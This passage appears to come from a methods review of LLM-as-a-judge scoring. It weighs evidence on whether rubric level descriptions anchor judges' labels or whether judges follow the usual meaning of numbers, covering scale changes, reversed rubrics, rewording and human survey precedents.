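Smith and Kendall (1963), in *Retranslation of Expectations*, developed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales to rate nurses. Head nurses named the qualities that mattered in the job and wrote short examples of behaviour that showed more or less of each. Other head nurses then matched the examples to the qualities, and Smith and Kendall kept only those matched to the quality they were written for. Judges rated how desirable each remaining behaviour was, and these ratings determined its place on the scale.

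The judges agreed closely about many of the examples, and the scale reliabilities were above 0.97. This is good evidence that the anchors had a stable meaning, but not that supervisors using them rated real nurses more consistently. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed later research on that question in 1975 and found little reason to believe that these scales produced more reliable or less lenient ratings than the alternatives. In 1980 Landy and Farr proposed a moratorium on research into rating formats.

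The nurses' anchors were specific behaviours, so they resembled scored examples at least as much as level descriptions. They had also passed a test before anyone used them. If someone writes a judging prompt without running that test, nobody knows whether two readers would match the same summary to the same description.

### The rival account

The rival account is that a judge forms a general impression of a text and converts it into a label, relying on what it learned in training both about good writing and about which answers get a 4. If so, a rubric's description of a 4 may not change the score the judge gives.

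| Test | Anchoring account | Impression and habit |
|---|---|---|
| Add level descriptions, then reword the instruction | Rewording cost falls | Rewording cost stays about the same |
| Compare familiar criteria with unusual ones | Descriptions help most with unusual ones | Descriptions help little with either |
| Give a number a meaning it does not usually have | Scores fit the description | Scores fit the number's usual meaning |

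The test in the top row needs four prompts, each run twice: two wordings of the instruction, with and without level descriptions. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta C = C_{\text{bare}} - C_{\text{described}},$$

which should be clearly positive if descriptions anchor the labels. None of the experiments below has this design, but several of them test part of the argument.

Some support for the rival account comes from models' internal activity. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) studied 25 small base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The models used separate rubrics for grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and other qualities to score English essays from a Taiwanese university test. For each quality, a larger model wrote worse versions of good essays, and two trained raters checked them. Comparing a model's internal activity on the good and bad versions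 gave a "direction" for that quality. In the two longer writing tasks, the directions for different qualities were distinguishable.

The researchers then pushed the models' activity along these directions while they scored. If the rubrics worked as separate controls, pushing along the grammar direction should have the largest effect on an essay with damaged grammar. But pushing along the vocabulary direction worked almost as well, and the matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the effect. This is consistent with a judge that combines all the criteria into one overall impression. Huang and colleagues note that human ratings may have the same structure. The largest model had only about 10 billion parameters, and a model trained to follow instructions might use its rubric more selectively. The experiment tested criteria, so it provides little evidence about thresholds.

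### Sixteen scales with and without a rubric

The largest comparison of prompts with and without a rubric is by Jo and colleagues, who tested whether a judge's scores stay consistent when the rating scale changes. Five models rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting.

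Each model used 16 scales, which combined three features:

- **Format:** any number in the range, or whole numbers only.
- **Range:** 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** centred on zero, such as -2 to +2, or without negative numbers, such as 1 to 5.

The researchers compared only pairs of scales that differed in one feature, which gave 40 pairs. They first converted every score to a number between 0 and 1. For a raw score $r$ on a scale that runs from $a$ to $b$, the conversion is

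$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}.$$

A 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.25. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between the converted scores $z_i$ and $z'_i$ that text $i$ gets on two scales:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i - z'_i|.$$

For semantic sensitivity, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds. For toxicity, these stand for not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. If text $i$ falls into category $c_i$ on one scale and $c'_i$ on the other, the measure is the share of texts that change category:

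$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i \neq c'_i].$$

The size of a move doesn't determine whether it crosses a boundary. A move from 0.30 to 0.36 crosses one, but the much larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 does not.

| Feature changed | Average shift in score | Texts that change category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put roughly one text in five in a different category. Toxicity was the least stable task, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category depending on which feature was changed, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment.

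The whole experiment was run with two kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt described the task and the scale. The rubric prompt also listed four or five dimensions of the quality, such as insult, threat and profanity for toxicity, and asked for a score on each before the final score. For every feature of the scale, sensitivity with and without the rubric differed by at most 0.007. The choice of prompt explained less than 0.1% of the variation in either measure, while the task explained 58.9% of the variation in how many texts changed category.

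### What the null result shows

Jo and colleagues reason that a rubric should steady scores if they move because the criteria are vague, but should make no difference if they move because of how models map judgements onto numbers. The rubric made only a tiny difference, which favours the mapping explanation and therefore the rival account, but this is weaker evidence against anchoring than the size of the difference suggests.

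The main reason is that the rubric and the scale affect different parts of the judgement. A list of dimensions with evidence for each should make the judge's impression more stable, while a new scale mostly moves the thresholds between scores. The rubrics described low, middle and high evidence for each dimension. This nearly defines every level of a 3-point scale, but it doesn't clarify the difference between a 6 and a 7 on an 11-point scale.

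The zero-shot prompts also all defined the low end, middle and high end of the scale, and the whole-number scales named the levels between as well. On the 5-point scale for political leaning, the labels were "far left", "left", "neutral", "right" and "far right". If short names like these already convey most of the meaning, a rubric can add little. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a prompt goes from undefined labels to defined ones.

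Some of the movement came from rounding, which no rubric could remove. If a perfectly steady judge's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding them to the three values of a 3-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average and put about 17% of texts in a different category. The observed figures for this change were 0.146 and 18% to 20%. Rounding may therefore explain most of the effect on the shortest scale. It explains little on the 21-point scale, where it would move scores by only 0.0125, compared with the observed 0.078.

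The researchers also did not subtract sampling noise. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the other two at their default settings, and the study does not report running any identical prompt twice. Its narrow confidence intervals come from resampling the texts, so they reflect how much the averages depend on the choice of texts, but not how much a verdict varies from run to run. Some of the 20% would probably have changed even if the same prompt had been run again.

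The missing rerun baseline also makes it hard to tell whether the rubric helps. Suppose that 20% of texts change category across scales with either prompt, but that rerunning the same prompt changes 5% without the rubric and 10% with it. The effect of the scale beyond noise would then be 15 points without the rubric and 10 with it, an improvement that the raw figures would not show. The rerun rates could equally be the other way round, in which case the rubric would have increased the effect of the scale.

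Finally, the task description stayed fixed within each kind of prompt, so the experiment measured a scale effect and not a rewording cost.

Another result from the same study is better evidence for the rival account. The models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third of scales that were centred on zero and allowed decimals, but only 12% to 22% on the matching scales without negative numbers. The prompts assigned the lowest number to comments with no toxicity, but the models seem to have used 0 for those, following its usual meaning instead of the one in the prompt.

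The sign results also weakly suggest that anchoring helps. Adding or removing negative numbers changed the category of 24.4% of texts when decimals were allowed, but 16.3% on whole-number scales, where more of the levels are named. The extra names may have helped, but whole-number scales also have fewer possible scores, which could produce the same difference.

### Longer prompts that reduced a scale effect

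In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found the same problem with negative numbers, but more text did reduce it in their experiment. Ten reasoning models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity on four scales: 1 to 7, -3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted all scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with each sentence's average rating from 10 or 15 people.

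The base prompt named the ends of the scale and, for sentiment, the middle. The short prompt for toxicity described the two ends more fully and added three scored examples. The long prompt gave scoring instructions for each anchor value, along with principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. The table shows how far the judges' average toxicity score was from the human average. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

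| Prompt | All four scales | Without -3 to 3 | Implied for -3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Short | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Long | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The error on the zero-centred scale fell by almost two thirds between the base prompt and the long one. Most of the drop came with the long prompt, which added instructions for each anchor value. This is what the anchoring account predicts, and it suggests that Jo and colleagues' rubrics failed partly because they described dimensions instead of labels.

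However, the extra examples are an equally good explanation. One example in the short prompt for the 1–7 scale gave a stereotype about slow, polite Southerners a score of 4. In a matching prompt for the -3 to 3 scale, such a sentence would get a 0, which would show the judge directly that 0 does not mean harmless. The long prompt had more examples, and nobody ran it without them. The measure is also an average over all sentences, so it can improve while many individual verdicts change. For sentiment, where the base prompt already worked well, the amount of detail made almost no difference.

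In a separate task, the same ten models decided whether answers to 600 very hard questions matched the correct answer. The long prompt included a strict rule that a single critical error makes the whole response false. Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt changed 2.5% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and only 0.6% the other way. Accuracy stayed near 96%, but the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Added text can therefore change verdicts in the direction of its content, which would not happen if a judge worked purely by habit. The effect was small because the models agreed on most answers under every prompt.

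### General and specific rubrics across languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) compared a general rubric, which gave a grading scale with simplified descriptions, with a specific one, which gave detailed rules for every grade. GPT-4o used both to grade reading-comprehension answers (XQuAD) and machine translations (WMT23) from 1 to 5. The same material appeared in several languages, and Fleiss' kappa measured how closely the grades agreed across them.

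| Rubric | Reply | Kappa, XQuAD | Kappa, WMT23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Grade only | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| Specific | Grade only | 0.215 | 0.115 |
| General | Grade and explanation | 0.321 | 0.128 |
| Specific | Grade and explanation | 0.224 | 0.120 |

The specific rubric lowered agreement in three of the four comparisons and left it almost unchanged in the fourth. Fu and Liu suggest that detailed rules were unnecessary because the model had already learned these common tasks well enough. This explanation is close to the rival account.

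The evidence has an unusual weakness, because every graded text was a reference answer that deserved a 5. Average grades were between 4.55 and 4.67, and with grades this uniform, a few stray ones lower kappa sharply. With explanations on XQuAD, the specific rubric raised the average grade from 4.57 to 4.67, closer to the correct 5, while kappa fell. The share of matching grades may have fallen much less than kappa, or even risen. There was also no repeat run, and the instruction stayed in English while the judged material changed language. The result counts against the idea that more detail always makes a judge more consistent, but it doesn't measure how rewording an instruction affects grades.

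### How much detail is worth adding

A rubric can also be long without defining more labels. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four small models score 12,100 essays by learners of English using a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version of it, or no rubric. The short version still gave every score from 0 to 5 its own line. Three of the models agreed better with expert ratings with either rubric than with none, but the long rubric raised weighted kappa by at most 0.01 over the short one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave higher scores and agreed less with experts as the rubric grew.

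This suggests that one line of rubric text per label gives most of the benefit, at least for agreement with experts. It isn't evidence that scores are stable across prompts, because Yoshida compared the scores, reduced to three levels, only with the experts' ratings.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how consistently LLM judges score the same response. They sampled five scores for each response and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On a benchmark with hand-written criteria for each task, GPT-4o's alpha was 0.908 with the criteria and score descriptions and 0.909 without them. Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.806 with them and 0.807 without. On another benchmark, removing the criteria and descriptions lowered alpha slightly for both models.

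When GPT-4o instead gave a score directly, without reasoning first, alpha on the benchmark with hand-written criteria was 0.912 with the rubric text and 0.818 without it. The other benchmark showed no such difference. A rubric that raises repeat agreement like this can increase the measured effect of rewording, even if it also makes verdicts match more often across wordings.

Yamauchi and colleagues also found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, both for repeat agreement and for correlation with human scores. This fits poorly with the anchoring argument, which implies that the undefined middle labels need descriptions most. A judge may be able to infer what a 3 means from the descriptions of 1 and 5. But the experiment did not vary the instruction, so the inferred meaning could still shift if the wording changed.

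Removing the rubric text lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591, although repeat agreement on the same benchmark stayed the same. The benchmark's criteria were specific to each task, so they contained information a model could not easily guess.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, found much smaller gains with more general criteria. They tested 34 criteria from eight datasets, and comparing two of their prompts comes close to testing the anchoring argument. One prompt gave only the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The other added a definition and a description of every score. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human scores was 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B's rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3's fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

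*Judging the Judges* (2024) tested four prompts of different length and detail. Only the strongest judges seemed to benefit from more instructions, and the others agreed less with people when given more. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that detailed guidelines made verdicts less variable but lowered Fleiss' kappa. Both can happen together when a judge uses one label more often.

Murugadoss and colleagues found that the gains depended on the criterion. The full rubric raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on a dataset of creative stories with unusual criteria, but only from 0.369 to 0.376 on the SummEval news summaries, which have standard criteria. This pattern suggests that descriptions help when they contain something the model would not have applied by default, which fits the anchoring account better than pure habit.

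The evidence is less encouraging for coherence, the task where Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording did by far the most harm. Models can already roughly identify a coherent summary, so a description may add little to their overall assessment. It could still make the threshold between a 3 and a 4 more consistent, which is where most of the changed verdicts probably occur, but that improvement would barely affect the correlation with human scores.

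## Whether judges follow the descriptions or the numbers

If level descriptions fix what labels mean, the number beside each description should not matter. Researchers can test this by reversing the numbers while keeping the descriptions, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions will then give an excellent text a 1, while one that relies on the usual meaning of numbers will still give it a high number, which now stands for poor quality.

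### One summary on a reversed scale

Suppose a judge uses the coherence rubric from the sample prompts to score this summary:

> Engineers found cracks in the Mill Street bridge on Monday. The council closed it the same day. The bridge opened in 1931.

The first two sentences belong together, but the third has only a loose link to them. The best description is "The order makes sense, but one connection between sentences is weak", so the summary gets a 4. After renumbering, the rubric looks like this:

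```
1: Each sentence builds on the last, and the whole reads as one account.
2: The order makes sense, but one connection between sentences is weak.
3: The sentences follow a visible line of thought, but it breaks once or twice.
4: Several sentences are out of order or unrelated to their neighbours.
5: The sentences have no visible connection.
```

The same description now stands beside a 2. To compare the two scores, the researcher converts the reversed score $s$ back to the normal scale:

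$$\tilde{s} = 6 - s.$$

On a scale from 1 to 10, the conversion is $11 - s$.

| Number returned on the reversed scale | Converted score | Compared with the original 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Same description |
| 3 | 3 | One level worse |
| 4 | 2 | Same number, but a description two levels worse |

The test can't show whether a judge follows the descriptions when it gives a text a 3, the middle of the scale, because a 3 converts to a 3. A judge that ignored the descriptions completely would still appear consistent on those texts.

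### Seven judges on five benchmarks

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test on four open-weight judges and three commercial ones from OpenAI, all at temperature zero. The texts came from five benchmarks:

- **SummEval:** the news summaries described earlier, scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency and relevance.
- **BiGGen-Bench:** 2,780 responses to varied tasks, each with its own rubric from 1 to 5.
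- **MT-Bench:** 960 chatbot answers, scored from 1 to 10.
- **JudgeBench:** 620 pairs of responses, of which exactly one in each pair is correct.
- **RewardBench:** 800 pairs of responses that test helpfulness and safety.

The judges scored each response separately, even in the benchmarks made of pairs. Each judge scored the responses twice with the normal rubric and once with the reversed rubric. The excess disagreement is calculated like the rewording cost, as repeat agreement (between the two normal passes) minus agreement across directions (between the first normal pass and the converted reversed scores).

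| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
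| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The excess was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 30 it was above 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. MT-Bench has ten labels, which leaves more room for mismatches, so its figures are not comparable with those from the other benchmarks.

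The descriptions decide most of these judges' verdicts, but the usual meaning of the numbers seems to shift a good many of them. Even gpt-4o-mini, which had the largest excess on SummEval, gave the same level in both directions for 65% of its scores. Rankings of the summarization systems by the judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.96 between the two directions, whereas a judge that ignored the descriptions would have reversed the ranking.

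The results for the commercial judges are much less certain. The paper does not state how many items these judges scored for the main results, but their published shares are consistent with samples of 120 responses on BiGGen-Bench and 60 on RewardBench. If so, gpt-5-mini's excess of 0.008 on BiGGen-Bench comes from a single response. The confidence interval for that excess extends to 0.100, so the result is little evidence that the judge is immune.

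It is also unclear whether the reversed prompts were reversed completely. Kim and colleagues state that only the score direction changed, but they print only the normal prompts. These all reserve the top score for responses with hardly any flaws, and most give the rule in numbers, telling the judge to "assign 5" only to such responses and "4 or below" to the rest. If a reversed prompt kept those numbers, the rule would contradict the reversed scale and cause disagreement by itself.

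### Why raw agreement misleads

Two judges on SummEval show why the second normal pass is necessary:

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement across directions | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma more than gpt-5.4, although similar shares of their scores changed (19% and 18%). When the prompt stayed the same, 14% of gpt-5.4's scores still changed, compared with only 2% of Gemma's. The reversal therefore accounts for nearly all of Gemma's changes but about a quarter of gpt-5.4's. Of the seven judges, Gemma ranks second by raw agreement but sixth by excess disagreement. On MT-Bench, it has both the highest raw agreement and the largest excess disagreement.

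The comparison is still not completely fair, because noise shrinks the excess as well as the rewording cost. If gpt-5.4's extra noise consisted of random replies spread evenly over all summaries and labels, it would reduce an excess of 0.169 only to about 0.14, still far above 0.042. Noise concentrated on borderline summaries could reduce it more. Gemma is probably more sensitive than gpt-5.4, but perhaps not four times as sensitive.

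Kim and colleagues also checked whether the reversed scale is simply noisier. For gpt-4o-mini, on 1,413 SummEval scores, repeat agreement was 90.2% with the normal rubric and 86.6% with the reversed one, while agreement between the two rubrics was 65.0%. That is 25.2 percentage points below repeat agreement with the normal rubric and 23.4 points below the average of the two repeat figures, so extra noise explains little of the effect for this judge.

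### Which criteria suffer most

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest excess on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency (whether the summary's claims follow from the article). Both Qwen judges and gpt-5-mini had an excess below 0.02 on consistency. The seventh judge, gpt-5.4, had its largest excess on consistency, at 0.087.

BiGGen-Bench groups its tasks by ability. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend, was among the three worst groups for six of the seven judges. Grounding, which requires a response to stick to the material provided, had the smallest average excess, at 0.040.

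Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a text against something outside it, such as a source article. Coherence can't be checked this way, so the judge has to set its own standard. This would also fit Bellibatlu and colleagues' finding that rewording the instruction changed coherence scores far more than factuality verdicts.

They present this only as a hypothesis, and some of their results contradict it. Safety was the second most affected ability even though its criteria are fairly explicit, and reasoning held up well even though it often has no fixed reference. They note that finding the cause would require rewriting the rubrics while keeping the tasks the same.

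### Do fuller descriptions help?

The SummEval prompt describes only the ends of the scale, from "very poor" to "excellent", while the BiGGen-Bench prompt describes all five levels for each task. If fuller descriptions fix the meaning of labels, reversal should do less damage on BiGGen-Bench.

The average excess is slightly smaller on BiGGen-Bench (0.082) than on SummEval (0.094), but this was true for only four of the seven judges. Two had a larger excess on BiGGen-Bench, and gpt-5.4 had the same on both. The two benchmarks also contain different texts and tasks, and the BiGGen-Bench prompt includes a reference answer labelled with the top score, which gives the judge another clue about the direction of the scale. The small difference in averages is therefore at most a hint that fuller descriptions help.

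Numbers can still affect the verdict when each one has a complete written description. On BiGGen-Bench, where the descriptions are tailored to the task, Gemma's excess was 0.123 and gpt-4o-mini's was 0.242. This fits the result of Jo and colleagues, whose rubrics did not make scores more stable across scales. Neither experiment varied the wording of the instruction, so descriptions might still protect a judge against rewording.

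### The order of levels, the symbols and a reference answer

Reversing a scale gives each description a new number. Li and colleagues made milder changes that kept each level's meaning the same. Their normal prompt described all five levels in ascending order and had no reference answer. They reordered the levels or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. In a separate test, they added a reference answer with a score.

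The table shows the percentage of scores that differed from those under the normal prompt on BiGGen-Bench. All the judges ran at temperature zero.

| Change | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
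| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer scored 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o's score changed because the levels ran from 5 to 1, it moved by 1.2 points on average.

The percentages overstate the effect of the prompt because Li and colleagues did not subtract the score changes that occur between identical runs. On the same benchmark, the judges for which Kim and colleagues report those changes gave different scores 3% to 19% of the time with the same prompt. GPT-4o's 16.5% under Roman numerals could therefore be mostly noise, but the 46.2% for Qwen3-8B is probably too large to be explained that way.

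Li and colleagues also advise choosing larger judges for their robustness, but the missing repeat run weakens this advice too. Qwen3-8B changed more of its scores than Qwen3-32B did, but it may also be noisier. Size did not help the two Qwen judges in the reversal test, where the 122-billion-parameter judge had a larger excess over its repeat runs than the 27-billion-parameter judge on four of the five benchmarks.

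Scores can also change without getting worse. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen-Bench, but their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. For GPT-4o, even a random order raised the correlation, from 0.567 to 0.595. No single format worked best for every judge and benchmark, so evaluators should test a format on the judge they plan to use.

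The reference answer changed the most scores for four of the five judges, but unlike the other changes, it adds information. A reference answer with a score of 5 generally brought GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small closer to human raters. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the response they were judging a similar score.

The judges' scores moved toward the score they were shown, although the number may not be the only cause. Other language models wrote a separate reference answer for each score from 1 to 4, so the text changed along with the number. Changing only the score attached to a single answer would isolate the number's effect.

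### People also take meaning from numbers

The survey experiment on negative numbers mentioned earlier comes from *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991). In 1988, a sample of 1,032 West German adults rated how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful".

On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people chose a number from 0 to 5. On the -5 to +5 scale, only 13% chose the matching numbers from -5 to 0. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the average rating was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

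The label "not at all successful" suggests a lack of particular successes at 0 but outright failure at -5. Someone whose life has gone neither well nor badly might therefore choose a low number on the scale that starts at 0 but the midpoint on the one that starts at -5.

Two further experiments make it unlikely that people avoided negative numbers mainly to make a good impression. In the first, 101 students filled in anonymous questionnaires about themselves or their parents, and the effect was about as strong for parents. In the second, 22 students drew conclusions from someone else's answers. They guessed that a person who rated satisfaction with their health at -4 had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 times for a person who gave the matching rating of 1 on the 0 to 10 scale.

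The effect also appeared when people rated politicians. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz et al., 1994) found that every politician got higher ratings on the -5 to +5 scale, both by mail and by telephone. Jo and colleagues mention that Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad found a similar effect in 2007, with people giving more positive answers on a scale from -3 to +3 than on one from 1 to 7.

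LLM judges make a similar shift when they rate toxicity on scales centred on zero. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the shift averaged 0.31 points after conversion to a 1 to 7 scale. Their human raters used only the 1 to 7 scale, so the study does not show whether people would shift in the same way.

Survey respondents had only a few words to interpret, whereas a full rubric describes each level in much more detail. But their answers show that people can use numbers to interpret words without ignoring the words. The number beside a vague description is a reasonable clue to its meaning.

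### Averaging over both directions

If the numbers pull scores one way on the normal scale and the other way on the reversed scale, averaging the two might cancel the pull. Let $q$ be the score a judge would give without any pull, and suppose that the judge's numbers come out too high by $b$ on the normal scale and by $c$ on the reversed one. Ignoring rounding, the normal score is $q + b$. The reversed score is $6 - q + c$, which converts to $q - c$. Their average is

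$$\frac{(q + b) + (q - c)}{2} = q + \frac{b - c}{2}.$$

The pull cancels completely only if $b$ and $c$ are equal, and nothing guarantees that. If a judge gives a text the same number $n$ on both the original and the reversed scale, the average of $n$ and $6 - n$ is 3, whatever the text. Averaging removes this judge's bias but leaves no information about quality.

Kim and colleagues compared the average with a single normal score. On SummEval and BiGGen-Bench, averaging improved the rank correlation with human scores for 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, mostly by 0.01 to 0.02. In 17 of 21 combinations on the three other benchmarks, it raised the share of pairs in which the better response won, by at most about 3 percentage points. Averaging requires twice as many calls to the judge.

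But any second call might help, because averaging two scores removes some noise and allows half points, which leave fewer ties between responses. Kim and colleagues therefore compared three ways of using two calls: two normal scores, two reversed scores, or one of each. They tested the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks, for a total of 20 comparisons.

Mixing directions clearly beat averaging two normal scores in four comparisons and clearly lost in two. It never clearly beat averaging two reversed scores. The largest gain over two normal scores was 2.84 percentage points, for Gemma on RewardBench, but there mixing was only 0.19 points better than two reversed scores. Most of the benefit of averaging seems to come from the second call, not the change of direction. Mixing still means the evaluator doesn't have to choose a direction, but there is little evidence so far that it makes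 scores more accurate than repeating the same prompt.

### Is reversal a fair test?

High numbers usually mean good ratings, so a reversed scale is unfamiliar as well as different. *When Bigger Is Better (and When It Is Not)* (Kyung, Thomas and Krishna, 2017) found that people struggle with such scales too. In seven experiments, consumers responded less to differences between product ratings when 1 meant good and 5 meant bad. The researchers attribute this to interference from the familiar rule that bigger is better.

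Treating higher numbers as better is a cultural convention. In Germany, lower numbers mean better ratings, according to Tuck School of Business' *What If a Five-Star Rating Was Actually Bad?* A language model has probably been trained on far more text in which higher means better, so it might understand a reversed rubric and still sometimes return the wrong number.

For the four judges in the two-call experiment, reversal changed many scores but does not seem to have made them less accurate overall. Accuracy should have fallen if unfamiliarity were the main problem. Subtracting the experiment's published differences from one another shows that two reversed scores matched the human ratings or correct answers better than two normal scores in 10 of the 20 comparisons, and worse in the other 10. Most of the differences were small.

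One explanation is that reversal mainly moves the thresholds between levels. A judge might become slightly stricter or more lenient but still put the texts in much the same order. This would have little effect on how systems rank, but it could decide whether a summary passes a release gate set at a score of 4.

Kim and colleagues conclude that relying on numbers undermines the validity of an evaluation, but the test does not support a conclusion that strong for ordinary rubrics. When 5 means excellent, the description and the usual meaning of the number agree, and a judge can use both. The risk is greater when they conflict, as on a severity scale where 1 marks the worst software bug, or in a strict rubric where a 3 means very good work.

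A fairer test would use labels with no usual order, such as colour names, so that a judge could tell which level is best only from the descriptions. Li and colleagues used letters and Roman numerals, which have a usual order, since A normally means the best grade and v means five.

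## When the rubric itself is reworded or rearranged

A rubric adds text to the judging prompt, and there are many ways to phrase that text. If each of the five level descriptions in the sample coherence rubric could be written in three equally good ways, there would be 3⁵ = 243 versions of the rubric. Having more versions may not change more verdicts, because each phrase may matter little, but it gives an evaluator more prompts to choose from. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that researchers could try one prompt after another until they get the result they want.

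*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests judges with typos, line breaks and synonyms, but treats a fully paraphrased or reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs a separate test. This approach works for a team that never edits its rubric, but it doesn't help two teams that write the same standard in their own words and then compare scores.

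A rubric can change in three ways without changing its meaning:

- **Paraphrase.** "Each sentence builds on the last" becomes "Every sentence follows from the one before".
- **Order.** The prompt lists relevance before coherence instead of after it.
- **Company.** The judge scores coherence alone in one prompt, and together with relevance and fluency in another.

### Paraphrasing the descriptions

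Few experiments reword rubric text and then compare the verdicts. Subasic and colleagues came close by paraphrasing whole judging prompts, which for two of their tasks include a description of every score. On both tasks, verdicts agreed much less across wordings than across identical prompts, so describing every score did not prevent rewording from changing verdicts. The paraphrases changed the instruction as well as the descriptions, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected the verdicts.

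Closer paraphrases did not produce higher agreement either. The correlation between two prompts' similarity in meaning and the agreement between their verdicts was -0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test, because most of the similarities fell in a narrow range, between 0.92 and 0.95. Subasic and colleagues also sorted their rewordings by type, such as a new role for the judge or a new output format. No type gave consistently higher agreement across models, so the results offer little guidance on how to phrase a rubric.

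### Turning the rubric into a locked checklist

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an early version of *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, presents a three-step method meant to leave the judge less room for interpretation.

In the locking step, before any scoring, a language model turns the written rubric into a fixed list of small checks, such as whether an essay contains a thesis statement. Each check gets a score of 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The software stores the list with a hash, a short code that would reveal any later edit.

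**Quoted evidence.** The judge rates every check and copies supporting sentences from the essay. A program confirms that the quotes really occur there and calculates a score for each quality. If $\mu$ is the average rating divided by 2, the score on a scale from 1 to $S$ is

$$1 + (S - 1)\mu,$$

rounded to a whole number. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 give $\mu = 0.8$ and a value of 4.2 on a five-point scale, so the score is 4. If there are too few valid quotes, the program caps the score.

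**Score alignment.** A regression combines the scores for the separate qualities into one number, $z$. The program then matches the distribution of $z$ to the distribution of human scores, using 200 texts that people have already scored:

$$g(z) = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\left(F_{\text{model}}(z)\right).$$

If people gave the top score to 5% of the essays, the 5% with the highest $z$ get it too.

The averaging in the middle step could absorb some effects of rewording. If a new phrasing lowers one of the five ratings from 2 to 1, the value falls from 4.2 to 3.8, which still rounds to 4. If it also lowers a second rating, the value falls to 3.4 and the score drops to 3.

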